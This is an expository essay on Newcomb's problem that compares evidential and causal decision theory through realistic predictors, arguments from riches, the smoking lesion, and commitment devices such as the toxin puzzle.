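A predictor that is right about 95% of people could be wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 5% of them. Someone with an unusual upbringing might think she belongs to such a minority. She would find that harder to believe if the predictor were right 99.99% of the time. Neal thinks private knowledge is the main threat to his construction when the predictor is less accurate.

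The model adds a trait that the chooser knows about and the predictor does not. There are two groups of equal size, the trait is equally common in both, and the predictor's quoted accuracy, R, is 0.7. The chooser knows her group and whether she has the trait, but not how either is related to one-boxing. If half the population has the trait, her probability of a correct prediction stays at 0.7. It rises to 0.735 if 80% of people match her on the trait, and falls to 0.562 if only 20% do. The predictor relies on the overall rate of one-boxing in her group, which mostly reflects what the majority does, so a member of the majority learns more about that rate from her own choice.

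At 0.562 the chooser can no longer use the quoted accuracy, but EDT still values one box at $562,000 and both at $439,000. Neal's inside condition is therefore stricter than necessary for the two theories to disagree. As with unequal error rates, they disagree if her two probabilities of a correct prediction add up to more than 1.001. In the most lopsided case in his tables, a chooser whose group makes up 20% of the population expects one-boxing to be rarer in the other group than in her own. She infers that the predictor probably expects her group to take one box. Her probability of a correct prediction is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. These add up to 1.056, so EDT still favors one-boxing, but by $55,000 instead of the $399,000 that an R of 0.7 would give.

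Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, reaches a more general result by assuming that the predictor has all the chooser's information and more. The predictor uses this information to form a probability ω that she will one-box, then tosses a biased coin so that it fills the box with probability ω. If she thinks the predictor knows no more about her decision than she does, ω is her own credence c that she will one-box, and she learns nothing about the contents from her choice. If she thinks the predictor is close to omniscient, she learns nearly everything about the contents from her choice.

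The cases in between depend on how far she expects the extra information to move ω away from c. Under Hoang's assumptions:

P(full | take one) − P(full | take both) = Var(ω) / [c · (1 − c)]

Var(ω) is the variance of ω as the chooser sees it. As before, EDT recommends one box when this difference is greater than K/M, or 0.001. The predictor needs to know only slightly more about her than she knows about herself for the difference to be that large. Suppose c is 0.5. If she thinks the extra information would move the predictor's estimate to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances, the difference is 0.04 and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $39,000. If it would move the estimate only to 0.51 or 0.49, the difference is 0.0004, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

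She will learn some things about herself as she deliberates. She may notice an early leaning towards both boxes, or think of an argument for taking them that seems clever and unusual. If the predictor worked only from something she can now observe in herself, her final choice would give her no further evidence of what it predicted, which is the basis of what philosophers call the tickle defence. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its groups secret, or make them so narrow that traits she thinks are unusual are common among their members. Secrecy seems more reliable, since she can always find some way in which she differs from the rest of a narrow group.

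### Whether anyone could face the problem

Some philosophers doubt that a real case could ever meet all these conditions. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets everything people naturally take the problem to specify. José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life cases others had proposed and concluded in 2018 that none was a true Newcomb problem. He challenged his opponents to describe one fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Even Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, thinks nobody has ever faced the problem or ever will.

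Neal offers his predictor as an answer to Bermúdez, and it handles the second half of the challenge well. A chooser who doesn't know her group has a clear reason to treat her decision as evidence about the box, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is. It is also plausible that groups of people one-box at different rates, as the predictor requires, since they differ in almost everything else they do.

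The rates are harder to obtain. People who answer a hypothetical question may choose differently when the money is real, so the predictor has to observe people who believe they are facing a real Newcomb problem. At that stage it has no record to show them. Neal proposes deceiving them. The organisers claim some accuracy R, perhaps bribing people to pose as past winners, and observe what each group does. They then check whether the observed rates would support the accuracy they claimed. If not, they try a lower figure on new people. Once the figures match, they can run the problem honestly, and later choosers will have a true belief about R based on true evidence.

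This search could fail if people who hear that the predictor is 70% accurate behave in a way that allows at most 65% accuracy, people who hear 65% allow at most 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal thinks this is unlikely. A less accurate predictor should lead more people to take both boxes, but he sees little reason to expect their choices to become less predictable.

The arithmetic supports him. The search needs to find only some claimed accuracy above 0.5005 at which people's behaviour allows a predictor to be at least that accurate. An exact match is unnecessary, since a predictor that could do better than R can lower its accuracy by replacing some of its predictions with coin tosses. The search can succeed even when very few people take one box. Suppose one-boxers make up 1% of one group and 2% of another group of the same size. If the predictor expects two-boxing from everyone in the first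 group and one-boxing from about 86% of the second, it is right about 57% of one-boxers and 57% of two-boxers. Any claimed accuracy between 0.5005 and 0.57 that produced these rates would therefore be enough. But estimating rates this low would take a very large sample, and nobody has carried out such a search.

Because of the deception, a chooser who knew how the organisers had obtained their rates would also have good reason to distrust any evidence of accuracy they showed her. Neal suggests that guarantees of authenticity might overcome this. He accepts that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will probably prevent anyone from ever running the scheme, and claims only that we can easily imagine it without supposing anything fantastic.

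The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a response to a chapter of Ahmed's book on evidential decision theory, proposes a different arrangement. The chooser first watches other subjects, who may be paid actors. If the organiser could temporarily stop her from forming memories, he could run the problem on two successive days and fill the box on the second day according to what she did on the first. He need not actually do this as long as she is fairly confident that he did, and the post suggests that many people would give his story a credence above 0.8. This arrangement handles private knowledge better than Neal's does, because an odd upbringing or a clever argument would probably have influenced her on both days. But it relies on a drug or technique that may not exist, or on her believing that it does.

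Neither proposal fully answers Mackie. Sorting people into groups is unlikely to give the near-certainty Nozick required. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. But his construction does answer the narrower doubt about whether EDT and CDT could disagree in a case without fantastic elements, since an accuracy of 0.6 or 0.7 is more than enough for that.

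## Switching to both boxes after the prediction

The argument for switching to both boxes after the predictor has acted has four premises:

1. The opaque box already holds M or nothing.
2. The chooser cannot alter its contents by choosing one way or the other.
3. Both boxes pay K more than one box if the opaque box is full, and K more if it is empty.
4. If one act pays more than another in every state that the acts cannot influence, it is the rational choice.

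So she should take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. The fourth premise is the principle of dominance in its causal form.

### Objections to the premises

Few people dispute the first premise. Scientific American (1974) discussed an objection from quantum physics, that an unobserved box might be neither full nor empty until someone looks. Its reply was to consider what one would choose if other people could already see into the box from the other side. A more serious doubt arises if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the chooser. There are then two choosers, one of whom decides before the box is filled, and she may not know which of them she is. The premise is safe if the predictor works in some other way.

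The second premise is harder to defend if the laws of nature determine every choice in advance. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga use this possibility to construct a dilemma for CDT, which *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) presents as two bets. Someone is confident that a certain deterministic theory of physics is true. In the first bet, she raises her hand to bet that it is true and keeps it down to bet that it is false, so it seems she should raise it. In the second, she wins a large prize if the early state of the universe was one that, under the theory, leads her to raise her hand. She also gets a small bonus for keeping it down. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT tells her to keep it down.

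To justify the second answer, she must think that the early state would have been the same whatever she did with her hand. But if that state leads to her raising it, keeping it down would make the theory false. This conflicts with the first answer, which assumes that the theory's truth doesn't depend on her hand. Elga proved that one set of credences cannot support both answers, provided the agent never counts an impossible combination of early state, theory and action as possible. Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same credences for both bets, because her expectations about her own choice shift as she thinks about different payoffs. The dilemma is a problem for CDT's general account of influence, but it matters less in Newcomb's problem because a predictor can work from rough statistics about people. Its success then gives no reason to think that the past would have been different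 if she had chosen differently.

The third premise compares what the chooser gets with what she would have got by choosing differently, and it holds only if the comparison keeps the prediction fixed. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) let the prediction vary with the choice. In their view, a woman who took one box and won a million would have won only $1,000 if she had taken both. David Lewis kept the past fixed by imagining a tiny miracle just before the choice. Viger and colleagues reply with a dilemma they credit to Terence Horgan. If the miracle leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is wrong, although the predictor is stipulated to be accurate. If the miracle changes the prediction, the box that held the million is empty.

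The first half of this dilemma is weak unless the predictor is perfect. Even a predictor that is right 99% of the time could be wrong about her. Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, makes the better point that, before choosing, she would be "a fool to disregard" the high probability that she will get only $1,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxers accept that probability but deny that it should guide her choice, so the dispute is about the fourth premise.

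Many readers who wrote to Scientific American attacked the fourth premise. Like evidential theorists, they objected that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Neither side seems able to defend its own test of independence without assuming its own theory. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, think that even the causal principle has counterexamples, but they still argue for two-boxing, using a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value. So even if the fourth premise is false in general, it doesn't follow that one should take one box.

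### A friend who can see into the box

Nozick made the argument more vivid by imagining a friend of the chooser sitting behind the opaque box, which is open at the back. The friend can see inside but is not allowed to speak. Whether or not the million is there, the friend hopes the chooser will take both boxes. So the chooser already knows what someone who wants her to be rich and knows more than she does would advise.

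An evidential theorist can reply that the friend's extra knowledge changes the question. The chooser's act gives the chooser evidence about what the box contains, but it tells nothing new to a friend who can already see inside. Elga's (2019) short play *Newcomb University* makes this reply look uncomfortable. Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor, Ms Neutra, a painful electric shock. Last week a device predicted whether she would do so. If it predicted that she would, it left Neutra alone, and if not, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Evidentia expects Neutra's total to be one shock if she administers the shock and twenty if she doesn't, so she thinks administering it is kind. Neutra remembers what happened last week, and either way she would rather not have another shock. She is in the position of Nozick's friend, and it seems cruel to ignore her.

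Elga pairs this with the story of Professor Causey, who keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets. Each outlet predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it shocks him either way, but slightly harder if he doesn't touch it. If it predicts that he won't, it never shocks him, and it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it. Touching is better in both cases, so he always touches the outlets and always gets shocked, while people who walk past never get shocked. Causey's choice seems as absurd as Evidentia's, but the two cases have the same structure, and almost every decision theorist has to endorse one of the two choices. Elga suspects that the details of at least one story mislead us. If so, the story of the friend behind the box is weaker evidence for two-boxing than it first appears, since the outlet story can produce an equally strong reaction in the other direction.

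### Leaning towards one box and switching at the last moment

Someone facing the predictor may be tempted to lean towards one box while it is watching and then take both. Whether switching late earns more money depends on what the predictor detects.

Suppose the predictor detects only which way people lean when it examines them, and is right about this 95% of the time. Half of them lean each way. Later, one person in ten switches, regardless of which way they leaned. The prediction matches the final choice if the predictor reads the leaning correctly and the person sticks to it, or if it misreads the leaning and the person switches:

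0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

For 1,000 choosers, the results are:

| Leaned towards | Took | Number of people | Opaque box full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 450 | 95% | $950,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 50 | 95% | $951,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 50 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 450 | 5% | $51,000 |

One-boxers as a whole average $860,000, and two-boxers average $141,000. If the chooser didn't know which way she had leaned, these averages would apply to her, and EDT would recommend one box. But if she knows that she leaned towards one box, she is in one of the first two rows. Her credence that the box is full is 0.95 whatever she does now, so she expects $950,000 from one box or $951,000 from both. EDT, like CDT, therefore recommends taking both. Both theories also recommend this to someone who knows she leaned towards both boxes, although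 she expects far less money.

Suppose the predictor forecasts the final choice and is right 95% of the time, both about people who will switch and about people who won't. A chooser who leaned towards one box has a 95% chance of finding the million if she sticks with one box and a 5% chance if she switches to both. Under EDT, sticking is worth $950,000 and switching $51,000. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of switching, her credence that the box is full is 0.86. Under CDT, that credence applies to both acts, so switching is still worth more, at $861,000 compared with $860,000 for sticking.

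EDT recommends sticking with one box as long as the predictor has a slight ability to foresee switches. Suppose it predicts from people's leanings, but also foresees a fraction f of the switches from one box to both and leaves those people's boxes empty. The box is then full for 95% of those who stay and for 0.95 × (1 − f) of those who switch. EDT favours staying when 0.95 · f · M is greater than K, which requires an f just over 0.001, so foreseeing two switches in a thousand would be enough.

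### Whether a choice can be detached from what came before

Viger and colleagues argue that a good predictor will foresee the switch because a rational person's choice comes from beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning that have to fit together over time. These also leave signs that the predictor can detect, even if she can't detect them herself. Her psychology is therefore a common cause of her choice and the contents of the box. Viger and colleagues imagine someone who convinces herself that she will take one box, reasons that she must have convinced the predictor too, and then reaches for both. Everyone could try this, they say, and the predictor would still be right 99% of the time.

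Viger and colleagues compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through can't change the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club, so a golfer with a sore shoulder might decide to swing hard and then stop. But if she does this, she will keep hitting bad shots, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing without the second. They conclude that one should treat the whole process, from the interview to the choice, as a single act.

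The golf comparison works well against a plan to switch that the chooser already has when the predictor examines her. The golfer's intention to stop her swing early spoils her shot because she has it before she hits the ball. But if a wasp stings her just after she hits a good shot and she drops the club, the ball flies on. Someone who first thinks of switching after the prediction is in a similar position, unless the predictor could have foreseen the thought. Even if it could, her switching is only evidence that the predictor left the box empty.

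Neal objects that the view of Viger and colleagues seems to conflict with common sense, since people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different conclusion. Changing one's mind in response to a new argument is not incoherent. Viger and colleagues do allow the chooser to change her mind several times and claim only that the predictor can foresee her final choice. The late-switch model shows how much depends on this claim about the predictor.

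Viger and colleagues also have to explain why the common cause should affect the chooser's decision. They agree that if she fell ill and a friend took her place, the friend should take both boxes, because nobody had predicted the friend's choice. In another of their cases, lifting the lid of the $1,000 box opens a trap door 99% of the time, and the million falls through it. Few two-boxers would lift the lid, and Viger and colleagues think Newcomb's problem is much closer to this case than two-boxers allow. But leaving the lid closed is also the right choice under CDT, because lifting it would cause the loss. If the million were certainly there, lifting the lid would have an expected value of $11,000, compared with $1,000,000 for leaving it closed. In Newcomb's problem, taking the $1,000 removes nothing from the other box.

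### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers make $900,000 on average and two-boxers make $101,000, and everyone can see this in advance.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this argument begs the question if it assumes that the rational act is the one with the highest average return. That average is the act's evidential expected value, so the assumption is EDT itself. He thinks the argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, namely that one-boxers are richer because they choose better.

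Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, offered a different explanation. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. Lewis said the predictor had "richly pre-rewarded" irrationality, using "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational act causes the reward. He wondered whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor could pre-reward irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be, and regretfully concluded that they could not. An evidential theorist who was sure that a particular choice had been richly pre-rewarded would consider that reason enough to call it rational.

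Wells illustrates Lewis's answer with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and grows rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000 a month. Blue is richer because of her eye colour, and would have been richer still if she had taken both boxes. The case shows that wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but it doesn't show that this is true in Newcomb's problem. Blue knows her eye colour, so she should take both boxes under EDT too.

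Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to show that a two-boxer may have had the opportunity to get the million after all. He adapts the kind of example Harry Frankfurt used to argue that someone can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided. Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine, M or O, and O pays $1,000. A chip in his brain looks for a pattern that always occurs just before he chooses M. If it finds the pattern, a man named Black sets the machine to pay an extra million whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting a million, so he had an opportunity to get a million.

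The argument works only for people who accept that someone like Black can remove an opportunity without ever intervening. It also seems to require a predictor that never misses a one-boxer. If the chip sometimes failed to detect the pattern, Jones could press M and get nothing, and a two-boxer could again say that the million was never available to him.

### A contest with equal opportunities

Wells then looks for a case where everyone has the same opportunities but the two theories still recommend different acts. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The chooser can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless because it doesn't change what is inside.

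After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take the box free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, the evidential values, before any fee, are:

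| What she knows about the light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| It is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| It is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She has not seen it | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the box must hold the cheque, because the light is always off when the predictor expects her to pay and the box holds the bill. If the light is on and she takes the box free, it has a one-in-three chance of holding the bill. EDT therefore recommends paying, and it recommends the same if the light is off. But before she looks, she would much rather take the box free. Her preference reverses because, three times out of four, people who pay see the light off and people who take the box free see it on.

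A follower of EDT who knows how she will choose after looking therefore pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box free, losing $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 a round on average. The same coin determines what is in both their boxes, so Wells thinks the difference in wealth here reflects the quality of their decisions. The follower of EDT would do just as well if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box free. Wells replies that the follower of CDT can't bind herself either, and still ends up richer.

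Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, answers that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. He also offers a case in which followers of the two theories have equal opportunities and followers of CDT do worse. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's main complaint as being that the two agents have different evidence about what will happen when they decide whether to pay the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson doubts that this helps Ahmed. In Newcomb's problem the one-boxer also expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so if such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument from riches is unfair too.

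Weatherson also presents a game that avoids the complaint. Only the chooser sees how a fair coin lands. She announces "up" or "down", and a predictor that has foreseen her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. Under EDT, she announces up on heads and down on tails, which reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42 units. Under the version of CDT that Gallow defends, she always announces up, so the predictor has to guess at random, and she averages 127. Most of the difference comes from a payoff of 400 units when the coin lands heads and the predictor guesses tails. If that payoff were positive but below 60, she would average more under EDT, although her strategy under each theory would stay the same.

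A payoff that is irrelevant to where the theories disagree can determine which theory's followers end up richer. This seems a good reason to distrust arguments from riches on either side. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that the sign of rationality is the wealth a person creates rather than the wealth she ends up with. A two-boxer does better by that standard, because her choice adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left her, but a one-boxer is unlikely to accept the standard as neutral.

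### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers have also looked for simpler cases in which an act is evidence of something bad without causing it. Nozick's example was a gene that causes both a terrible disease and a preference for academic life. In the best-known case, the smoking lesion, Susan believes that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and that smoking doesn't cause cancer. She enjoys smoking, so she is better off smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke.

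EDT seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose Susan values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking then has an evidential value of −29 and abstaining −10, so EDT recommends abstaining.

The philosopher Ellery Eells and others have replied with the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, and Susan can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose 30% of people with the desire get cancer whether or not they smoke. Once Susan knows she has the desire, smoking is worth −29 and abstaining −30, so EDT recommends smoking. Similarly, the late switcher already knew she had leaned towards one box, and she learned nothing more about its contents from her final choice.

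Ahmed accepts that EDT recommends smoking in such a case, but he thinks the case no longer tests EDT against CDT if Susan can feel the tickle. Neal therefore imagines a lesion that causes no tickle. Everybody knows the facts and wants to smoke, and people with the lesion tend to adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Susan's choice would then be her first evidence of the lesion, so EDT would recommend abstaining, while CDT would still recommend smoking.

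Eells and Ahmed reject this version. Eells argues that a lesion could affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not which decision rule she uses. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, which a preference for CDT could not explain. Neal replies to Eells that, whichever side is right, many careful people have spent decades making mistakes about decision theory. He replies to Ahmed that one can stipulate that everyone knows about the correlation.

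Both replies seem sound, but Neal's version provides weaker evidence than the familiar one because people's intuitions about it are less clear. He supports his answer by comparing it to a case where you notice that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational. He doubts that you would then expect to avoid cancer by acting irrationally.

### One prediction for everybody

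In Neal's impersonal problem, where everyone's box is full if most people would take one box and empty otherwise, EDT recommends one box to a typical chooser who doesn't know what the majority would do. The payoffs in the two possible populations are:

| | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|
| **95% take one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **5% take one box** | $0 | $1,000 |

The two-boxers in a one-boxer's population are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers, whichever kind of population it is. She therefore can't ask the two-boxers why they aren't rich. She expected to be richer than they were only because she took her choice as a sign that most people would take one box.

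The argument from riches applies again if one pools two populations of 1,000 people, one with full boxes and one with empty boxes. The 1,000 one-boxers then average $950,000 and the 1,000 two-boxers $51,000, because most of the one-boxers are in the population with full boxes. These averages are the evidential values of the two acts. An evidential theorist can say that this is the right comparison for someone who doesn't know which population she is in, but taking one box can't move her from one population to the other.

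Neal uses this case to connect the smoking lesion with the standard problem. If the chooser is a typical resident of Toronto, her choice may resemble other people's because of shared genes, the climate or a book that many of them have read. She couldn't list all these influences, and under CDT she doesn't need to, since taking both boxes is better whatever they are. When a predictor sorts people into groups, two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same group. One-boxers average more overall because more of them belong to groups for which the predictor usually fills the box. For this kind of predictor, Lewis's answer to the argument from riches seems right.

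### Paying to learn the cause of one's choice

The philosopher John Pollock, whose argument Neal discusses, imagines that the predictor relies on a gene with a "one-box" variant and a "two-box" variant. A $500 test would reveal which variant the chooser has, and therefore whether the opaque box is full. Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes once she knows her variant, whichever it is. Since the result would not change what she should do, he concludes that she should take both without paying for the test.

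EDT seems to recommend paying. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time, so taking one box untested is worth $950,000. If she takes the test, she will end up taking both boxes, and the value of doing so depends on what her decision to take the test indicates about her:

| What taking the test indicates | Credence that the box is full | Value after the $500 fee |
|---|---|---|
| She would otherwise have taken one box | 0.95 | $950,500 |
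| Nothing either way | 0.50 | $500,500 |
| The predictor expected her to take both boxes | 0.05 | $50,500 |

EDT recommends paying for the test only in the first row, where it recommends paying up to $1,000. That row is plausible if the test is a rare offer that arises only after the prediction. A causal theorist would never pay for the test, so someone willing to pay would probably take one box otherwise. Neal makes the same point about the lesion that affects people's decision rules. He thinks EDT would recommend that Susan pay to find out whether she has it and then smoke regardless of the result, which seems to him clearly irrational.

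In other cases, EDT recommends paying to avoid information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, EDT therefore recommends paying up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between $900,000 and $101,000. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding. Elga's Professor Evidentia likewise puts her fingers in her ears when Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week.

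Viger and colleagues object to cases where the chooser looks first, because she could then do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected, and no predictor could be right about her. This doesn't affect Wells's point, because followers of either theory take both boxes after looking, which makes them easy to predict.

Ahmed's defence, as Neal quotes it, is that the chooser faces a different problem once she gets the information, because her act is then no longer a sign of what is in the box. It can therefore be rational to take one box without the information and both boxes with it. Calling this change irrelevant because her causal powers stay the same would assume that EDT is wrong.

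This answers the charge of inconsistency, and a follower of EDT who pays not to look does expect to end up richer than one who looks. Neal replies that if the follower of EDT knew every influence connecting her choice with the prediction, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. He thinks one-boxers resist this conclusion because a realistic case would involve far more influences than a single gene, and knowing them all is hard to imagine. But Ahmed could accept Neal's claims about a fully informed chooser and still deny that they apply to someone who lacks the information.

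## Committing to one box before the prediction

A follower of CDT who takes both boxes can still wish she had acted differently before the prediction. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered its information, for instance by scanning the chooser's brain. During this stage she can still influence whether the predictor fills the opaque box, and Burgess advises her to commit to taking one box. In the second stage she no longer has that influence, and he advises her to take both.

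Burgess, like Viger and colleagues, thinks that the prediction and the choice have a common cause in the chooser's psychology. Viger and colleagues conclude that she should take one box, but Burgess thinks the usual argument for one box relies on evidence she doesn't have. While she is deliberating, she has not yet taken one box, so her taking it is only hypothetical evidence that the opaque box is full. On her actual evidence, taking both boxes always has the better expected outcome. This will not persuade an evidential theorist, but the advice about the first stage does not depend on this dispute. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so.

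Nobody can successfully follow both pieces of advice, because anyone whose commitment works ends up taking one box. The advice for the second stage is for people who heard about the boxes too late or had no way to commit.

### The value of a commitment

Take a follower of CDT who will two-box unless she commits herself. Let p₁ be the probability that the opaque box would be full if she committed, p₀ the probability that it would be full if she did not, and c the cost of committing. Then:

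U(committing) = p₁ · M − c

U(not committing) = p₀ · M + K

Committing is better when:

(p₁ − p₀) · M > K + c

K counts as a cost because she gives up the transparent box.

If the predictor is right with probability R whether or not she commits, p₁ is R and p₀ is 1 − R. At R = 0.9, committing raises the chance of a full box from 10% to 90%. That is worth $800,000, less the $1,000 she gives up, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000. At R = 0.51, the most she should be willing to pay is $19,000. If committing is free, the condition becomes (2R − 1) · M > K, which holds when R is above 0.5005. EDT starts to recommend taking one box at the same accuracy.

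The formulas match, but here the probabilities measure what her commitment would bring about, which is why CDT can use them.

The predictor's record with ordinary choosers may therefore be a poor guide to the value of committing. Neal's predictor does better than chance by sorting people into groups. Signing a contract would not change the chooser's group, so p₁ equals p₀ and a follower of CDT would not sign. But a predictor that reads contracts might be nearly certain to fill the box for someone who had signed one. If p₁ were 1 and p₀ were 0.1, committing would be worth up to $899,000.

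An unreliable commitment can be valuable too. Suppose she would keep it with probability s, and the predictor forecasts her final choice with accuracy R. Her gain, before any cost, is:

s · [(2R − 1) · M − K]

At R = 0.9, a commitment that she has an even chance of keeping is worth $399,500.

### How long the opportunity lasts

To influence the prediction, the chooser must commit before the predictor gathers its evidence, which may be well before it makes the prediction. If it scans her on Monday and fills the box on Tuesday, a contract she signs on Monday night is useless unless the predictor also looks for contracts. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes an extreme case in which the predictor makes its prediction before the chooser is born. Nothing she does can influence the prediction, so under CDT she should take both boxes even if she has a perfect means of committing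 herself.

She may not know whether the predictor has already gathered its evidence. If h is her credence that it has not, committing is worthwhile when h · (p₁ − p₀) · M is greater than K + c. At R = 0.9, a free commitment is worthwhile if h is greater than 1 in 800. If committing costs $10,000, h must be greater than about 1.4%.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, considers a chooser with a different doubt about timing. She thinks the predictor may be able to see her choice and then change the contents. A credence of about one in a thousand in this possibility is enough for her to take one box, as it is for any other suspicion that her choice affects the contents.

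Neal discusses the philosopher Peter Slezak's suggestion that a predictor could use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Nearly all of the chooser's deliberation would then come before the prediction and could influence it, so CDT could recommend settling on one box. Neal does not accept this as a version of Newcomb's problem, because he thinks EDT and CDT conflict only if the chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes.

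### Penalties, reputations and habits

The chooser can commit to one box by arranging a penalty for taking both. Before the predictor examines her, she might deposit $2,000 with a lawyer, who will give it away if she takes both boxes. Taking the transparent box as well would then gain her $1,000 but lose her the $2,000, so CDT recommends leaving it. Any penalty above $1,000 is enough, because the second box adds only $1,000 whether or not the opaque one is full. She expects never to pay the penalty, only the lawyer's fee, and to go without the deposit for a time. The arrangement fails if she can cancel it after the prediction or persuade the lawyer to release her.

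A public promise could work in the same way if she would lose friends or future business by breaking it. The promise would also give the predictor evidence of what she will choose. But the standard problem mostly excludes such losses. Neal, for example, stipulates that choosers care only about the money from a single episode. If she would lose nothing by breaking the promise, it could influence the prediction only by making her appear likely to take one box, and that appearance could be misleading.

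Schwarz describes a stronger commitment than a penalty, in which a person turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. When the boxes arrive, she carries out the plan without making a decision. In his view, a rational person could end up with one box this way, although she could not rationally decide to take one box once the boxes were in front of her.

A disposition to one-box could help people who don't know that a predictor will ever examine them. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks everyone should acquire this disposition in advance. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new case, but people with the disposition get $1,000 and people without it get $1,001,000. If both predictors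 are perfect, the disposition gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the new one. It therefore raises average winnings only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the new one.

Schwarz sees no reason to think either case is more likely. A commenter on his post replies that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a good reason to become trustworthy, and CDT can accept it, but it is a weaker reason to adopt a habit that applies only to predictors and boxes.

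### The toxin puzzle

The simplest way for the chooser to commit would be just to decide to take one box. The predictor would detect this decision when it examined her. But a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka suggests that a rational person may be unable to make such a decision.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. If she does, the money reaches her bank account hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind.

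The money is harder to earn than it first looks, because she can foresee that by the afternoon she will already have the million or have missed it, and that drinking will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink, which seems to leave her unable to intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight does not help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Her son suggests that she promise to drink, to someone who would never release her from the promise, or that she arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as signing away her assets to her least favourite political party or hiring a hitman to kill her. The billionaire's contract forbids all of these, as well as hypnosis.

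Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. In his toxin puzzle, a person offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin has a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, draws the same lesson from Newcomb's problem, where someone can have a reason to intend to take only one box without having a reason to take only one.

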